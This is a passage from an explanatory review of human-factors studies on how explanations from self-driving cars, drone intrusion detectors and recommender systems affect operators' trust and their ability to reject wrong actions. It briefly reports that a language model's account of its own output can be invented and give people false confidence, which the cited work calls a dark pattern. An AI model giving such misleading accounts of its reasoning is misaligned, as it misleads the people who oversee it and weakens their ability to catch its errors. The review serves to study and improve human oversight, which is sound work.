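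Display A can do more harm than no explanation. If accepting a wrong action does *k* times as much harm as overruling a right one, the total harm is 30 + 10*k* without an explanation and 5 + 18*k* with display A, so display A is worse whenever *k* is more than about 3.1. Display A's performance also depends heavily on the system being reliable. If only half of the actions were right and the operator accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, display A would lead to about 52 correct decisions, compared with 56 without an explanation and 81 with display B.

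A trust questionnaire might still favour display A, because its operator accepts 93 actions in total and display B's operator accepts only 75.

### Explanations that raise trust whether or not it is deserved

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment that used something like display A. Students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, while an automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the aid didn't deserve the trust.

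For a reliable aid, this is the result SRI wants. Gervasio and colleagues cite the study but don't mention the undeserved trust. The explanation probably led to that trust because it was general. Knowing why an aid sometimes makes mistakes can make them seem forgivable without helping the operator spot the next one. A three-part display explains one action at a time, so it could do better, but only if the operator can check what it shows.

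Placebic explanations, which have the form of a reason but add no information, sometimes seem to work. An invented example is "Changing route because a different route is needed". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises earlier research by Langer and colleagues in which people accepted less informative excuses for smaller inconveniences. They noticed when an explanation was missing, but an empty one could satisfy them. Langer and colleagues proposed that people consider the content carefully only if something prompts them to.

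Operators may read an explanation of an emergency stop more critically than one of a detour, because a sufficiently alarming action might prompt closer scrutiny. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones. An experiment on a three-part display should therefore include a version with the same three windows but no useful information. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of the layout for the effect of the facts and reasons.

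Knowing the subject offers some protection against misleading explanations. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites studies in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially when they knew little about the subject. For example, a passenger who knows the road may doubt a bad reason for a detour that a newcomer would lack the knowledge to question.

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) warns that a language model's account of its own output can give people false confidence in an invented statement. If they later discover that the account doesn't describe how the model works, they may stop trusting the system even where it is reliable. The paper calls it a dark pattern, an interface design that misleads its users, to present such an account as an explanation.

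### When the car drives well but explains itself badly

Kaufman and colleagues tested what happens when a self-driving car does the right thing but gives a wrong explanation. Their 232 participants watched videos of simulated drives, each 10 to 30 seconds long. Every participant saw nine scenes in three versions, which differed only in the explanation.

In one scene, the car slowed for a pedestrian. The accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the right action but mentioned a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The third had the same error and also gave the wrong action, merging right. Kaufman and colleagues call the error in the second version a wrong "why", but in a three-part display it would be in the context.

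After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on it in that situation or take control themselves.

| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car | Would rely on it | Satisfaction with the explanation | Confidence in its driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.59 | 37% | 6.38 | 5.16 |
| Right action, wrong context | 3.48 | 24% | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Wrong action and context | 2.71 | 16% | 2.20 | 2.84 |

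People disliked wrong explanations and also had less confidence in the car's driving, even though the driving hadn't changed. When the car named the wrong action, confidence fell further if that action would have caused an accident. All the differences between versions were statistically significant.

Whether this loss of confidence is reasonable depends on where the mistake came from. If the car misclassified the pedestrian as a cyclist, it might also mispredict how the next pedestrian will move, so some doubt is justified. If a separate program wrote the wrong word, there is no reason to trust the driving less. The participants couldn't tell which had happened, and a passenger in a real car usually couldn't either.

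The mistakes were also unusually easy to spot, because participants could see the road and saw each scene with three different explanations. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. A supervisor who can't see the road might do the same.

Omeiza and colleagues compared specific explanations that expose a car's mistakes with vague ones that hide them. Thirty-nine people wearing virtual reality headsets took three rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the car used vague words, such as "vehicle" for a bicycle or "traffic sign" for a red light. On the other two, it used specific words but misidentified something, in 1 of 22 explanations on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. The car drove correctly on all three rides. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

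| Explanations | Feeling of safety | Anxiety | Urge to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

People were significantly more anxious on the ride with many mistakes than on either of the others. Their urge to take over was significantly stronger on that ride than on the one with vague explanations, but not significantly stronger than on the ride with one mistake. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations made people feel less safe. The results don't support this, because the average feeling of safety was almost the same with vague explanations as on the ride with one mistake, and none of the safety comparisons involving vague explanations were significant.

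Vague wording seems to keep passengers about as calm as accurate, specific wording does. This may be acceptable for passengers who can't take over and whose car makes only harmless mistakes, but it removes the evidence an operator needs to catch mistakes. One participant on the ride with many mistakes wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road because "I wanted to be sure the vehicle is taking the right decision." The ride was unpleasant, but a supervisor should watch the road this way when a system keeps misidentifying things.

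Neither experiment shows how people respond when a car drives badly but explains itself well. Kaufman and colleagues left three scenes out of their analysis because the car had broken the speed limit, crossed the centre line or failed to yield properly. However, they cite research in which driving errors quickly damaged trust and explanations did little to build trust in a car that performed poorly. This suggests that a good explanation can't easily preserve trust when passengers can see the car driving badly, but it reveals little about mistakes that become visible only later, such as a detour based on an old traffic report.

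### Chat and dashboard explanations of drone alerts

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (August 2026) asked 57 people to check 20 alerts from software that detects attacks on drones' communications. The software was wrong about six of the alerts, which makes this study closer to the 100-action example.

Nguyen and colleagues divided the participants equally among three groups. The first saw only the software's verdict. The second had a dashboard that showed which measurements had contributed to the verdict and what would have changed it, and let participants alter a measurement to see the effect on the verdict. The third could ask a language model questions, which it answered in ordinary sentences based on the same evidence. The researchers recorded each person's decision before and after they used the interface.

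| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to the software's right one | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy. But as with display A, part of the improvement came from people agreeing with the verdicts more often. Someone who accepted all 20 verdicts would have been right 70% of the time, almost as often as the people who used chat.

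If each decision was a simple choice to accept or reject the verdict, the averages imply that people without an explanation accepted about 10.6 of the 14 right verdicts and 4.2 of the 6 wrong ones. Those with the dashboard accepted about 13.0 and 4.2, and those with chat about 13.0 and 4.8. On this rough estimate, explanations helped people accept right verdicts but did not help them reject wrong ones.

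The last row of the table is more worrying. It shows that when participants' first answers were right and the software was wrong, those who used chat usually gave up the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent sentences made it easier to accept the advice without checking the measurements behind it.

It is less clear that chat was worse than the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues report overall tests across the three groups, but no direct comparison of these two. With 19 people per group, the difference between 29% and 11% is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference between 57% and 11% is much harder to attribute to chance.

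The explanations in the study also covered alerts rather than a drone's own actions. Participants checked incidents afterwards, so they didn't have to decide mid-flight whether to let a drone continue. They had experience with AI or machine learning, but Nguyen and colleagues don't describe them as working drone operators. The result is a good reason to test chat explanations carefully before adding them to a three-part display, but it doesn't establish how operators would respond to an unexpected detour.

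### Trust ratings and observed reliance

People with chat nearly always gave up their correct answers when the software was wrong, but Nguyen and colleagues' questionnaires did not show this. Participants rated their trust at 4.23 with chat and 4.20 with the dashboard, and found chat slightly more useful, at 4.10 against 3.90.

Some studies use measures that fall between a trust rating and an observed decision. Kaufman and colleagues asked participants whether they would take control, but the participants were watching videos and never had to drive. In the study by Omeiza and colleagues, people reported an urge to take over from a car that didn't let them. A stated choice is closer to behaviour than a general trust rating, but people may act differently when taking over means putting down a phone and steering.

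Counting how often an operator accepts a system's actions is better, but the total doesn't show whether the accepted actions were right. If acceptances rise from 60 to 93, the operator may have stopped overruling good actions or may have stopped checking. Researchers need to include wrong actions in the experiment and count acceptances of right and wrong actions separately, as in the 100-action example.

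It also helps to record each operator's own decision before showing the explanation, as Nguyen and colleagues did. An operator who disagrees with a bad action both before and after seeing the explanation has resisted it, while one who switches to the wrong answer has probably been persuaded by it. However, people who have to answer first may think harder than they would at work.

Trust ratings are useful if researchers collect them after each action rather than once at the end. If trust is well calibrated, it should be higher after sound actions than after unsound ones, and a single final rating can't show this. In the 2016 experiment on unmanned vehicles, trust ratings and performance rose together, so higher trust is not a bad sign if decisions improve too.

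### Features that could help operators reject a bad action

Context that the operator can check has the best experimental support. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and had to decide whether to send a probe to the surface. Some first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Everyone then studied charts of the proposed landing and made a decision, which they could change after seeing the computer's recommendation.

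The researchers first tested 90 people with a computer that was always right, then another 90 with one that was right 60% of the time. With the unreliable computer, people who had seen the context were significantly less likely to accept bad advice (*p* = 0.0006). Their agreement with it fell towards 40%, so they still accepted much of it. Agreement with good advice tended to rise, so the overall pattern matches display B.

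The technique calibrated people's trust, according to the paper's abstract, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly. The improvement was in their behavior. People who saw the context also reported more effort and mental demand, a disadvantage for an operator who is already busy.

The experiment made context especially helpful because the unreliable computer failed only in certain weather, and participants could see the weather. They also learned whether the computer rated the conditions risky or safe. This rating was always correct, even when the final recommendation was wrong, and may account for some of the benefit. The facts shown were always true, so the study doesn't cover cases like the faulty altimeter.

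Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether making people engage with the information would improve their decisions. Some participants answered questions about the context, such as which satellite was closest to Mars, and some had to mark each landing chart as "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe". Marking the charts did not significantly improve decisions. Nguyen and colleagues recommend cognitive forcing functions, which require people to pause and think before they decide, but did not test one. Like requests for approval, these functions probably suit only the few actions that do lasting damage.

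Some evidence also supports showing the system's uncertainty. Omeiza and colleagues describe a study by Kunze and colleagues in which an animated heartbeat showing an automated vehicle's uncertainty helped operators calibrate their trust and improved their situation awareness. In another study, an uncertainty display at the edge of the driver's vision reduced workload and improved performance when drivers had to take over. These results are more relevant than ratings of an explanation because they include how well people took control.

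The displayed uncertainty has to be informative, though. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included wrong verdicts with high confidence and correct verdicts with low confidence, so that participants couldn't rely on the confidence score. An operator who learned to trust such a score would make worse decisions. Gervasio and colleagues also propose that an agent ask its supervisor for help when it is unsure, but they don't report testing whether this improves supervisors' decisions.

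The evidence on whether showing rejected options increases trust is mixed. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compared full explanations with contrastive ones, which mention a rejected option. Contrastive explanations led to higher trust in a system that deserved it. Full explanations led to less trust than no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complex. But people did not consistently prefer contrastive explanations. The study also doesn't show whether either kind helps someone reject a bad action.

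The alternative in a contrastive explanation also has to be one the operator had in mind. In one scenario, an agent used a spatula to flip a pancake, and the explanation compared this with tossing the pancake in the air. It didn't mention that the pancake was ready to be flipped, which may be why participants didn't prefer it. An explanation for the drone that crosses a no-fly zone would have the same problem if the supervisor expected the drone to wait and the explanation compared crossing with something else.

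Admitting error is the least tested of these features. Dzindolet and colleagues explained why an aid might make mistakes, which increased reliance on it. That differs from admitting that a particular action may be, or was, wrong. After the detour, for example, the car could display: "Station Road was clear. This car used a traffic report from 30 minutes ago." This could reduce the passenger's trust in old traffic reports without reducing trust in the car's braking.

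The display could also make passengers less likely to check the car's next detour, if they admire how open it is about the reasons for the last one. An experiment to test this would need to follow passengers through several later actions, some based on fresh reports and some on old ones, and record which ones they overruled.
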